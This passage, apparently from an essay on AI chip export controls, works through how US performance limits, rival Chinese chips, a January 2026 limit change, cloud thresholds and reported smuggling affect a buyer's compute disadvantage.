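The American limit determines a buyer's disadvantage only if the buyer cannot get better chips elsewhere. The disadvantage per chip is the TPP of the best chip in the world divided by the larger of the limit and the TPP of the best chip the buyer can get elsewhere. If the world's best chip has a TPP of 36,000 and the limit is 2,400, a buyer with no better source has a disadvantage of 15. If a Chinese manufacturer offers enough chips with a TPP of 12,000, the disadvantage falls to 3.

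If the rival manufacturer's chips also double in performance every 16 months, the disadvantage stays at 3. If they double every 24 months, it reaches 6 after four years. In that case, the controls on chipmaking equipment, which affect how fast S can grow, matter more than the TPP limit.

Governments also change the limit, L. In January 2026 the highest performance at which a Chinese buyer could hope to get a chip rose from 2,400 to 21,000 TPP. If officials approve the applications, the disadvantage relative to a B200 falls from a factor of 15 to 1.7, which offsets about four years of progress at the faster rate. But the cloud threshold becomes stricter if nobody changes it, because it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Its 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s but only 333 B200s.

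Smuggling is the remaining source of supply. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is about a million chips, slightly more than the 890,000 that the January rule might allow. For the companies that obtained them, the gap was much smaller than one would expect from the published limits.
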